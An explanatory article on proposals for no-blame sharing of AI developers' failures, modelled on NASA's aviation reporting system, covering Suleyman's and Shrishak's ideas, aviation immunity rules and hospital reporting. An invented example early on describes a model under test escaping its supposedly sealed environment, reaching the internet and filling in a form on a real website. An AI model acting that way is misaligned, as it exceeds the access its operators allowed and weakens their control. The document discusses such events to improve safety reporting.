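# No-blame sharing of failures among AI developers, on the model of aviation

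## The proposal and its terms

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to a neutral body with limited risk of punishment, and the rest of the industry can learn from the reports. Since about 2022, several writers have proposed that companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) report their failures in the same way. Two invented cases illustrate what these writers want to change.

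A pilot who misreads a chart and strays into restricted airspace, without causing a collision, can report the mistake to a system that NASA runs independently of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the pilot's name, and its analysts file the report with similar ones, so they can notice if other crews have misread the same chart. The regulator ordinarily waives the fine or suspension for an unintended mistake of this kind.

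An AI developer tests a model in what its engineers believe is a sealed environment. The engineers later find in the logs that the model reached the open internet and filled in a form on a real organisation's website. They may understand their failure as well as the pilot does, but they have no comparable routine for reporting it. They can tell their managers or keep quiet. The managers can fix the fault and say nothing, or they can write to the website's owner, publish an account or notify a government. Any of these disclosures may lead to a lawsuit or bad press, and a rival about to run the same kind of test may never hear of the problem.

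The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) made an early version of the comparison, calling for a culture in which AI developers routinely share useful information about failures. It conceded that many of aviation's safety measures had come only after catastrophic accidents. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) gives a practical reason to protect people who report failures. Without a guarantee of anonymity, they might hesitate, and the industry would lose information it needs. A book published between the two articles brought the idea to a much larger audience.

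### Suleyman's eighth step

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, headed the start-up Inflection AI when he and the writer Michael Bhaskar published *The Coming Wave* (2023). The book argues that technologies such as AI and synthetic biology spread by default and that societies must find a way to contain them. Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as the ability to monitor a technology, curb it and, if necessary, close it down.

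Chapter 14 sets out ten steps towards this, arranged as concentric circles. The innermost is technical safety work in the laboratory. Further out are audits, export controls on chips, new kinds of company, government licensing and treaties. The eighth step is culture, under the heading "respectfully embracing failure". Suleyman and Bhaskar call the list "not a complete map" in the previous chapter, and they hold that no step would be enough alone.

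The eighth step starts from a complaint about technology companies. They like to talk about embracing failure, but they mean commercial failure, and they are much less open about breaches of privacy or safety. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that owning a language model that has set off a flood of misinformation, or a drug that has harmed people, is far more uncomfortable than owning a product that nobody buys.

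In aviation, by contrast, airlines and their regulators treat a crash as evidence of how a system failed. They share the findings across the industry, even with competitors, where another business might keep them as a trade secret. Suleyman wants AI companies to do the same. When a technology company finds "any kind of risk, downside, or failure mode", he argues, its first act should be to "safely communicate to the wider world". The aim is for one company's remedy to reach the others before they need it.

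Suleyman also asks for restraint. He thinks scientists need something like the doctor's Hippocratic oath, and that they should pause before building and again before publishing. He no longer wants openness with knowledge to be the default. This is in tension with his demand that companies tell the wider world about every failure, since a full account of how a model came to give useful advice on making a pathogen would itself help someone make one. Presumably the word "safely" is meant to cover such cases, but he does not say how a company should tell a safe disclosure from an unsafe one.

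He also leaves open other terms that aviation's system depends on. "Any kind of risk" sets no threshold, although a developer testing a new model may find hundreds of failures. The accounts would go to "the wider world", where nobody has the job of collecting them, comparing them or asking the sender follow-up questions. He promises nothing to the engineer who speaks up or to the company that lets the engineer do so.

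Some of his other steps bear on these gaps but do not fill them. He would have governments license the developers of the most sophisticated systems and require them to keep records and monitor how their products behave in use. But a licensing authority is poorly placed to receive admissions of failure because it can revoke the licence, and American aviation routes its reports through NASA largely for this reason. He also proposes an international AI Audit Authority that would not regulate directly. That body comes nearer to the role, but auditing tends to miss the problems nobody thought to look for, which a reporting system is meant to catch.

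Suleyman seems to have meant the eighth step as a norm more than a law. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), Rob Wiblin asked him which commitments should become legally mandatory for the major laboratories. Suleyman answered that some of the voluntary promises seven companies had made to the White House that July should become law. He then named three priorities of his own: disclosure of the size of each company's latest model, a framework for harmful capabilities such as coaching in bioweapons, and a ban on using models for electioneering. He did not list a duty to report failures, though the White House promises did include helping outsiders find and report vulnerabilities.

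Suleyman's own account gives reason to doubt how much norms can achieve. He told 80,000 Hours in the same conversation that he had spent much of his decade at DeepMind trying to build in outside oversight, and that "power doesn't want that". The best-known attempt was a Google ethics board with nine independent members, who had no legal power to block a technology and saw only what the company chose to show them. The board took two years to set up and fell apart within a week of its announcement. It collapsed because of a public row over one member's past remarks, so it is weak evidence that companies bury bad news, but better evidence that an arrangement resting on goodwill alone can end very quickly.

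Reviewers disagreed about the ten steps as a whole. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa welcomed them as "remarkably broad and balanced". Mitcham and Fuchs called the policy proposals the "most provocative and problematic aspect of the book". A reviewer for the US Air Force's Air University found most if not all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost involved. Joshua Huminski, in the Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* (2023), called the steps "generally sensible" and thought that a culture of disclosing failures would help developers improve through repeated learning. But he suspected that in practice the world might never contain the technology, only the damage.

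These objections are strong against a treaty or a worldwide audit body but much weaker against the eighth step. A reporting system costs little compared with a licensing regime, can start without the agreement of rival powers, and has worked in aviation for decades. If it fails in AI, it will more likely be because companies and their staff see no advantage in taking part. Suleyman gives them few reasons to do so.

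### Shrishak's near-miss system

Kris Shrishak proposed a more definite design the same year in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Shrishak works on technology policy at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and previously researched cryptography and internet security. The proposal begins with harms that AI systems are already causing, such as discrimination and manipulation. These become known mostly through press reports, which existing efforts to catalogue AI incidents then draw on.

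He complains that a catalogue built this way cannot prevent the incidents it lists. Newspapers usually report failures that have harmed someone, so an event usually reaches the catalogue only after the harm is done and a journalist has found out. When a filter catches the bad output, or an engineer happens to look at the logs in time, there is no victim and hence no entry. Yet these near misses show which safeguards work, and how narrowly. One of Suleyman's suggestions has the same weakness, since his audit step would begin with keeping close tabs on "publicly available harmful incidents", which have already happened and become public.

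Shrishak would therefore collect near misses and learn from how people prevented a serious incident. He wants reports from the developers and designers of AI systems and from deployers, the organisations that use the systems. This group is wider than the technology companies Suleyman addresses, which is sensible because a hospital or a bank may see a model go wrong in ways its maker never will.

He also argues that no one needs to invent the system from scratch, because aviation's approach can serve as a guide. It is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. Voluntary reporting lets people send in events that no rule obliges them to mention, which include nearly all near misses. Confidentiality means that the recipient may know who sent the report but does not pass the name on. Anonymity goes further, because even the recipient does not know who sent the report and so cannot call to ask what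 happened next. A non-punitive system does not penalize the sender for the mistake described.

Because the system is voluntary, Shrishak says that developers and others should also have incentives to report. Pilots have an incentive because reporting helps protect their licences. This is the hardest part of the design to carry over from aviation, because an AI company has no comparable licence and a near miss it keeps to itself may never be discovered. A promise not to punish the company for that near miss may therefore offer it very little.

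### What the words mean

An *incident* here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operator had set. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not. When the model filled in a form on a real website, that was an incident even if the form did no damage, because its operator had meant to confine it to the test. If a network filter had stopped the request, the same behaviour would have been a near miss.

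Someone who counts only actual harm would call both versions near misses. In aviation, near misses are themselves called "incidents", as opposed to "accidents", according to an LSE review of a study of airline safety investigators. An airline's incident reports may therefore consist largely of events in which nothing bad happened, while an AI incident database may consist largely of events in which something did. Comparing the two totals without allowing for this difference would be misleading.

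*No-blame reporting* means that nobody is punished for an honest mistake once it is reported. The phrase is slightly misleading, because no serious industry forgives everything. In practice, aviation applies a rule called *just culture*, which protects honest errors but leaves recklessness, intentional violations and crime open to punishment. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, the Federal Aviation Administration drew this approach from James Reason's 1997 work. Reason described an "informed" culture with four interdependent parts: people report what goes wrong, they trust the organisation to treat them justly when they do, and the organisation is flexible and learns. Employees should feel free, and perhaps obliged, to speak up even when they made the mistake or broke a procedure.

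In the website case, just culture would protect an engineer who accidentally misconfigured the test environment and then reported it, but not one who knowingly switched off the network filter to meet a deadline, or one who deleted the logs. Most real cases fall between these, and someone has to decide whether the engineer is protected.

### Publishing, reporting and not punishing

Publishing failures, reporting them to an authority, and not blaming staff for them are separate practices, though writers on this subject often conflate them. A company may publish a candid account of a failure and then dismiss the engineer responsible. It may report the failure to an authority that keeps the report secret, so that other developers learn nothing from it. Or it may treat its staff fairly, so that they admit their mistakes to one another, but disclose none of those mistakes outside the company.

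In aviation, people report failures privately to the neutral body and are protected for doing so, and the public receives the lessons without the names. Suleyman, who tells AI companies to inform the wider world, asks them for more publicity than aviation asks of its pilots and offers them less protection. Shrishak's design is much closer to aviation's. The difference matters because publicity can weaken protection: a signed public account of what went wrong can be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

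It also matters who is protected. A pilot who reports is usually the person who erred. When an AI agent oversteps its limits, the human error came earlier, in how somebody trained, configured or supervised the system, and often several people share it. An engineer may fear the company, which may in turn fear a regulator, so a promise to only one of them doesn't help the other.

By late 2026 AI developers publish some of their failures voluntarily, and laws in California and the European Union require the largest developers to report certain others. Whether these arrangements together amount to the kind of culture that Suleyman and Shrishak had in mind depends mainly on whether people who know about a failure have good reason to report it even when nobody outside the company would ever have discovered it. A count of disclosures cannot show whether they do.

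## How aviation protects people who report their mistakes

### TWA Flight 514

America's aviation reporting system grew out of a crash much like one that another airline's pilots had narrowly avoided a few weeks earlier. On 1 December 1974, bad weather diverted TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, to nearby Dulles. The aircraft was still 44 miles out, at 7,000 feet, when a controller cleared it for the approach. The captain took this to mean that the crew could descend immediately to the lowest altitude on the chart. "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," he told the first officer. On the way down he noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the crew talked it over and decided the clearance had lifted the restriction. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

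The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach in October. They missed the mountain, landed, worked out their mistake afterwards and told their company. United investigated and spoke to the controllers at Dulles. According to *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, an account by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United then warned its pilots that the words "cleared for the approach" generally left them responsible for their altitude. United saw no need to send the FAA any recommendations, and the notice never reached TWA's pilots. The FAA accepts that the accident might not have happened if the warning had been shared more widely.

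Linda Connell, who directed NASA's reporting system until 2018, remembers differently how far United's warning went. She told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, in its *Safety through confidentiality*, that United had raised the confusing wording with the FAA, which "said it didn't know what to do with the information". In both accounts, the warning did not reach other airlines' pilots.

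A reporting system would have warned TWA's pilots that this clearance could be misunderstood, but the warning might not have been enough, because someone still had to fix the problem. After the United flight, the airline and the Dulles tower had agreed that controllers would give the clearance only at about 30 miles, and would follow the aircraft on radar unless they had more urgent work. Weeks later, a controller cleared the TWA flight at 44 miles and stopped monitoring it. The NTSB also found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers understood the terminology differently, and had not resolved the difference.

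### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started its own reporting programme on 30 April 1975. In the circular announcing it, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency admitted that many incidents went unreported because people feared enforcement. If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive discipline for everyone involved, except in cases of recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crime or an accident. But reports went to the FAA itself, which would keep senders anonymous only if they asked and only as far as the law allowed.

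Connell says that the programme received no reports in six months, and that the pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them. William Reynard, an earlier director of the NASA system, mentions only "misgivings" in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Connell may be remembering the six months imprecisely, since the FAA signed its agreement with NASA in August 1975, less than four months after the programme started. Either way, the FAA had concluded that it was the wrong body to receive the reports.

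NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began receiving reports on 15 April 1976 and got 1,464 in its first three months. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, found that about 99 per cent of the senders had given their names, although they could have reported anonymously. The FAA had offered to waive discipline both before and after NASA took over, so NASA's neutrality and firmer promise of confidentiality probably account for most of the difference between the two periods.

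NASA neither licenses nor employs airline crews, but it depends on the FAA to fund the reporting system. Connell said in 2018 that the budget had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports set a new record every year.

### One report's path through the system

In August 2026 NASA published a report from a private pilot who had been flying alone up the Californian coast. The pilot had asked air traffic control at least four times for permission to cross the controlled airspace around Monterey and got no reply, although the controllers were answering other aircraft. The pilot therefore descended to 1,300 feet to pass beneath the outer ring of that airspace, which begins at 1,500 feet, but then turned to stay within gliding distance of land and flew into the inner core, where the controlled airspace reaches the ground. The pilot noticed and turned back, having gone half a mile in and stayed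 about a minute.

In a report included in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), a pilot admits to losing track of the airspace while flying low over water, and thinks it would have been better to climb over the whole area. Nobody was hurt and no controller called. The pilot also complains that radio reception south of Carmel has been poor for years and suggests putting a relay on a ridge there. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) exists to collect reports like this, in which people both admit mistakes and explain what went wrong. Reynard wrote in the 1990s that people admitted to human error in more than 70 per cent of the reports.

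Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers, drone operators and members of the public. The form takes about half an hour. There is no deadline for telling NASA about a hazard, but a pilot who wants protection from a penalty must file within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew, or should have known, about it. Connell said about 42 per cent of reports involve no rule-breaking.

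The form has a strip at the top with the sender's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and later sends it back as proof that the pilot filed. Under the circular now in force, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA keeps no copy of the strip unless the report concerns an accident or a crime, so the pilot usually holds the only proof. In 1976, NASA kept a temporary file of dates and places, without names, that the FAA could check before punishing anyone. The FAA made 169 enquiries in the first three months and found a matching report in only 16 cases.

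Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They give the report a rough category, check it for anything urgent, and group it with other people's reports of the same event. Some reports then get a full analysis, in which an analyst codes the event using a fixed vocabulary so that others can search for it later. If something is unclear, the analyst can phone the sender, but only before NASA returns the identification strip, because after that NASA no longer knows whom to call.

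The analysts then remove whatever might identify the sender, including the names of people and companies, and often replace the airport with the fictitious "ZZZ". They left Monterey in the coastal report, presumably because a warning about poor radio reception is of little use without the location. Finally, NASA destroys the original. The FAA says that no breach of confidentiality has occurred under NASA's management.

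If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA acts before this process is finished. It removes the identifying details and sends an alert to whoever can fix the problem, usually the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint, enlarge and move a painted X on a stretch of pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway. But NASA can't order recipients to act. In the first three months it sent 130 alerts and got 108 answers. Seventy of those reported some action, and in 19 of the 70 cases the work had begun before the alert arrived.

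About 7 per cent of reports go into the public database, according to Connell, or under 20 per cent, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA keeps a broad category for each of the others. Anyone can search the database for free, and the monthly bulletin CALLBACK prints the most instructive reports, including the one from Monterey. Competing airlines can therefore read about each other's mistakes without learning whose they were. NASA tells readers that it does not check whether the reports are true.

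By its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It averaged about 400 reports a month at the start. In June 2026 it received 11,992, nearly half from airline and air-taxi pilots, and sent 35 alerts. Processing reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

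### What the immunity covers

The FAA protects people who report their mistakes in two ways. First, section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars it from using a report made to NASA under the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions.

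The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or an event that shows the pilot is unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The pilot must also be able to prove that they sent the report within the ten days.

The Monterey pilot would probably qualify for the waiver, given a clean record and a prompt report. The aircraft was broadcasting its position throughout, so the FAA could have discovered the intrusion without help from NASA. According to Air Facts Journal, the FAA normally has other information about the event, and the pilot produces the strip in response. The waiver is worth having partly because pilots expect the FAA to find out anyway.

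The two promises don't cover the same events, which leads to some results that a reader of the circular could easily miss:

| What the report describes | Can the FAA use the report? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? | Does NASA remove the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation, reported in time, clean record | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inadvertent violation, reported late or within five years of another finding | No | No | Yes |
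| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | No | No | Yes |
| Event showing lack of competence, without an accident or crime | No | No | Yes |
| Accident or crime | Yes | No | No |

Someone who tells NASA they broke a rule on purpose keeps the confidentiality but loses the waiver. Neither promise covers accidents or crimes, and NASA gives hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples of such crimes. It asks people not to send reports of accidents or crimes, and passes any it receives to the authorities with the names attached. It forwarded twelve accident reports in the system's first three months.

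Pilots can report as often as necessary, because a report does not count against anyone. But if the FAA makes a finding against a pilot and waives the penalty, the finding stays on the pilot's record and makes another waiver harder to get for the next five years. In 1975 one report protected everyone involved, but the waiver now covers only the person who filed, so a captain and a first officer should each send their own report.

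These terms are a compromise. The waiver was broader until July 1979, when the FAA narrowed it after controversy. Reynard thought that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the whole system, at a time when people also wanted effective enforcement. He considered the promise about evidence essential, but thought a reporting system could conceivably start without any waiver of penalties. The promise about evidence also has the stronger legal basis, since the ban on using reports is a regulation, while the waiver rests on a circular in which the FAA says the document lacks the force of law.

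Both promises bind only the FAA. An employer who learns of the mistake from another source can still discipline the pilot, and an injured passenger can still sue. De-identification gives some practical protection, because once NASA has destroyed the original report, there is little left for a lawyer to obtain.

Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, once clipped the corner of the busiest class of airspace because another transmission had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he writes that he reported the mistake because the report went to a public institution with no interest in assigning blame. He then gives the limited immunity as a further reason.

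### Airline programmes and company disclosures

Most ASRS reports now go to the reporter's airline before they reach NASA, the neutral recipient, rather than coming privately from a pilot. In 2025, NASA's *Supporting Statement* put the total at roughly 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines forwarded 107,100, or 85 per cent, from their own reporting systems.

Many of these airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) under an agreement with the FAA and usually the union. Employees report to the company's programme, and an event review committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA decides by consensus whether to accept the report and what to do about it. An accepted report may lead to extra training or a change of procedure. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes the FAA as saying that such a programme resolves safety issues "through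 corrective action rather than through punishment or discipline".

The committee includes the regulator and the employer, the two parties a pilot has most reason to fear, and gives the pilot's union an equal voice. The FAA's rule, which Corporate Compliance Insights quotes, bars both the company and the FAA from using the written report to start or support a case against the employee, even if the committee rejects the report. They may still investigate and punish the employee using other evidence.

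Unlike NASA, the committee in an airline's programme knows the company's routes and training, and can arrange a fix with the people who would have to carry it out. But the company has an interest in what the reports contain. NASA's paper *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that an organisation may suppress useful information if it looks bad or would help a competitor, and that liability can distort what people admit even when they have some immunity. Unless the airline shares its reports, the rest of the industry doesn't see them, as happened with United's warning in 1974. Most ASAP programmes do support sharing with NASA.

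More than 500 aviation organisations have such agreements, according to Air Facts Journal, and smaller companies can share an agreement. The programme described in the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, so more than one person often reported the same event.

ASAP protects employees, and the FAA has a separate policy for companies that break rules. Under that policy, set out in the FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020), the agency forgoes enforcement when a company detects its own violation, discloses it to the FAA and promptly corrects the cause to prevent a recurrence. The company is named in the report and must fix the problem to avoid enforcement, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA need only have made an honest mistake and sent the form in time. The company policy is the closer precedent for AI developers, because the company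 is often the party with the most to lose from a disclosure.

### Mandatory reporting in Europe

In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers, ground handlers and airport safety staff to tell their organisation about any occurrence that poses a serious safety hazard. They have 72 hours after learning of the event to report it, except in exceptional circumstances, and the organisation passes the report on to the authorities. Airlines, manufacturers, maintenance firms and airports must run internal systems to collect these reports.

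An occurrence is any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or that could do so "if not corrected or addressed", so near misses are reportable by law. A separate list names specific kinds of event, such as structural defects and near collisions, so that staff do not have to decide each time whether the definition applies. Administrative errors with no effect on safety are exempt.

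Article 16 of the regulation, *Protection of the information source*, writes just culture into law, because it would be cruel to make people report and then use their reports to punish them. It protects them from penalties by the state or their employer based on what they have disclosed. In the version that Britain kept after leaving the EU, the protection covers ordinary carelessness but not wilful misconduct, or cases where someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Each organisation must also consult its staff representatives and adopt internal rules that put just culture into practice.

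The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also has its own confidential reporting channel. Anyone in the industry can use it to report malpractice that might otherwise stay hidden, for instance because their employer is responsible.

European authorities received over 350,000 reports in 2024, according to EASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026). That is nearly three times the annual figure for ASRS, but it is little evidence of who is more candid, because the European reports are mainly required by law and the ASRS reports are voluntary. Reynard argued that compulsory systems gather more reports but poorer ones, because people fill in the boxes and worry about how their answers will be used. Volunteers write more because they want someone to pursue the problem.

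It is also unclear whether a rise in reports is a good sign. EASA regards it as a sign of a healthy safety culture. When the Air Charter Safety Foundation's reports fell in 2025, it called this encouraging because its members' fixes might be working, but it also promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". Both readings are plausible, so a reporting system shouldn't be judged by its volume alone. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. Other evidence is needed to determine whether protected reporting makes flying safer.

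### Accident investigation under Annex 13

After a fatal accident, a public investigation replaces confidential reporting. The international rules for these investigations are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for its member states. Under these rules, an investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors may do that in separate proceedings.

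The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, through a body independent of its aviation regulator. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives, as may the airline's home country. This gives investigators access to the manufacturer's knowledge without putting it in charge. The investigators publish a final report and send recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident. A country that receives a recommendation from another country's investigators has 90 days to explain what it has done or plans to do, or why it will do nothing.

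Investigators who work "without blame" still name mistakes. In the TWA case, the NTSB gave the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause, and said the captain should have seen from the chart that 1,800 feet was too low. It also asked why a competent crew would make that mistake. It found that duties were not clearly divided between pilots and controllers, that the chart's two views gave different impressions, and that the regulator, the FAA, had let a known confusion persist. The FAA might have found it harder to reach that last conclusion if it had run the investigation itself.

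The NTSB made 14 recommendations. The FAA then ordered airlines to fit equipment that warns pilots when they are getting close to the ground, and changed its procedures so that controllers would state altitude limits when clearing planes to approach for landing. It also set up the reporting system. The FAA would have had much less to fix if the investigators had stopped at pilot error.

### The seven tests

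Aviation spreads these protections over several institutions, none of which provides them all. Together, their main features give seven tests for any industry that wants to follow aviation's example.

1. Honest reporters go unpunished. Whoever could punish them has promised beforehand not to do so for an honest mistake. The FAA's waiver meets this test for the regulator only, while the European rules extend the protection to employers.

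2. Near misses count. People can report an event that harmed nobody, such as a minute in the wrong airspace, and the recipient wants to hear about it.

3. The recipient neither employs nor punishes the people who report. NASA passes. An airline's own programme does not, although the union's seat on the committee makes up for some of this.

4. The recipient removes names. This includes the company's name as well as the individual's, along with any detail that would let a reader work out either.

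5. Lessons reach everyone, rivals included. United's notice to its own pilots in 1974 was accurate and prompt, and failed this test completely.

6. An independent body investigates serious events without apportioning blame. It can obtain the evidence, and it is free to criticise the regulator as well as the company.

7. Someone checks that fixes follow. Aviation is weakest here. NASA can send an alert but cannot insist on a repair, and under Annex 13 a state owes the investigators a reply, which may be a refusal. The FAA's bargain with companies is stricter, since a company that does not correct the fault has no claim to leniency.

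## Whether protected reporting improves safety, and whether it transfers to AI

Flying became much safer in the decades when protected reporting spread, and advocates of copying aviation usually assume that the reporting made it safe. But aircraft, training and regulation also changed in those years, so it is hard to say how much reporting contributed.

### The fall in fatal accidents

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures air safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die. That chance fell from one in 350,000 in 1968 to 1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, roughly halving every decade, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*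 (2026), the fatal accident rate for commercial jets was 60 per cent lower in the past ten years than in the ten before.

Much of the improvement in aviation safety came before NASA received its first report in 1976, so NASA's reporting system can't explain that part. Boeing data quoted by Flight Safety Foundation show more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, though few jets were flying in 1959, so a handful of crashes could produce a very high rate.

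Later improvements have other plausible causes. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares generations of jets. The generation introduced from 1980 had digital navigation displays and terrain warnings. Its rate of crashes in which the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground, as on TWA Flight 514, was 87 per cent lower than the previous generation's. Fatal losses of control fell by 91 per cent with the next generation, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits.

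Airbus sells the newest generation of aircraft, so it has an interest in these comparisons. The comparisons probably overstate the effect of the equipment, because newer jets have also benefited from later training and air traffic control. Airbus itself partly credits regulation, training and safety culture. Barnett likewise suggests a combination of causes, including collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of the FAA and NTSB.

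His figures also suggest that equipment cannot be the whole explanation. Deaths per boarding were 36.5 times as high in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best, although airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers. Poorer countries may have older aircraft and worse airports, but the quality of their institutions probably matters too, and reporting is one part of that quality.

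The causes are also hard to separate. Ground-proximity warnings, for example, became compulsory for airlines after the TWA investigation. When a report or an investigation leads to a new device, a statistical comparison of aircraft will show any safety gain as an effect of the device.

### Better evidence

Following individual reports is more informative. In the reporting system's first three months, about two in five of NASA's alerts led to action that the recipient had not already begun. That is respectable for a body that cannot give orders, though nobody knows how many accidents those actions prevented. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also cites research showing that the system provided information that no other source did.

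The clearest measured effect in their review comes from a very different kind of reporting, laws in some American states that require companies to tell the state attorney general when they suffer a data breach. Kesari found that these laws reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 per cent. Some laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to stay silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

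Wei and Heim think the laws may have worked by deterring companies from careless practices. If so, reporting helped because companies feared it. This is good evidence for compulsory disclosure, but not much evidence about no-blame reporting, which is supposed to work by removing fear.

Amy Edmondson, now a professor at Harvard Business School, found evidence about fear almost by accident when she joined a study of medication errors in hospitals in the early 1990s. She expected the better-run nursing teams to make fewer errors, but they appeared to make more. Adjusting for how ill the patients were made the result slightly stronger.

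Edmondson suspected that the better teams were more willing to admit their errors. Another researcher, who hadn't seen the error counts or her survey results, then spent a couple of days with each unit. He found that people talked about mistakes much more freely in some units than in others. Harvard Magazine describes the eight units as ranging from punitive to supportive. In one of the harsher units, a nurse who had made an error felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

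This supports the European regulator's view that a high number of reports can be a sign of health, while a low number may mean only that people are afraid to report. Similarly, ranking AI developers by the number of failures they disclose could put the most candid company last. But Edmondson studied only eight units, and she showed that openness brings more errors to light, not that it reduces harm to patients.

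### Medicine's attempt to copy aviation

Hospitals have tried to copy aviation on a very large scale. Around 2000, reformers in Britain and the United States urged them to collect reports as airlines did. Staff would report any unintended event that had harmed a patient or could have, someone would investigate, and other hospitals would learn from it. The reformers' favourite example was a defective orange wire in an aircraft. If one airline finds the defect, every operator of that aircraft type soon knows to check for it.

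In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department measured how much these systems missed. The inspectors had identified harm in a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and they asked the hospitals for any matching reports. All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but the systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the harmful events, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. HealthExec's *OIG: Only 14% of patient harm events are reported* notes that staff had reported only two of the 18 most serious events, those that had caused death or permanent disability.

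Fear of punishment may not have been the main reason events went unreported. Hospital administrators said that staff had not thought 61 per cent of the events reportable, and that another 25 per cent were of a kind staff normally reported but had not in these cases. The administrators may have preferred this explanation to one that reflected badly on their management. If they were right, a promise of immunity would have done little about most of the missing reports, and a clear list of what to report would have done more. The inspectors recommended such a list.

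Reporting an event did not always lead to change. Levy (2012), in *Tracking Adverse Events*, quotes the inspectors' figures, which show that hospitals investigated 28 of 40 reported events and changed a policy after five.

The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in 2018, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports the results. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) puts the share missed at 49 per cent, based on surveys about 266 events at 154 hospitals, with unclear answers on another 16 per cent. The later study also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other kinds of surveillance, so its much higher capture rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 14 per cent.

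Mandatory reporting did not solve the problem either. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured to an outside authority, but they reported only five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. The sample is tiny, but the inspectors had found the same weakness more than a decade earlier.

Carl Macrae, who has studied both airline and hospital safety, thinks medicine copied the wrong part of aviation's approach. Airlines had decades of experience investigating accidents before they built reporting systems, and they treat a report as a reason to start an inquiry. Hospitals built the forms, categories and databases but not the teams of investigators. Macrae compares what they built to the 47 filing cabinets of old investigations that British Airways had in 1989, most of them of only historic value.

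Health-care reporting systems defined incidents so broadly that they collected many routine events. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the British health service's national system, and another report of a fall seldom taught anyone anything. Many hospitals also had staff report to their own managers, whereas airlines typically use a separate safety team that answers to the board. Health services also began to judge hospitals by the number of incidents they reported, which gave hospitals a reason to manipulate the numbers.

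Some researchers were more hopeful than Macrae. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to him, came from a group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care and developed a method for drawing lessons from them. The group agreed with him that collecting more reports does not solve the problem by itself. The two positions are compatible, since an archive can contain useful lessons that nobody has the time or responsibility to extract.

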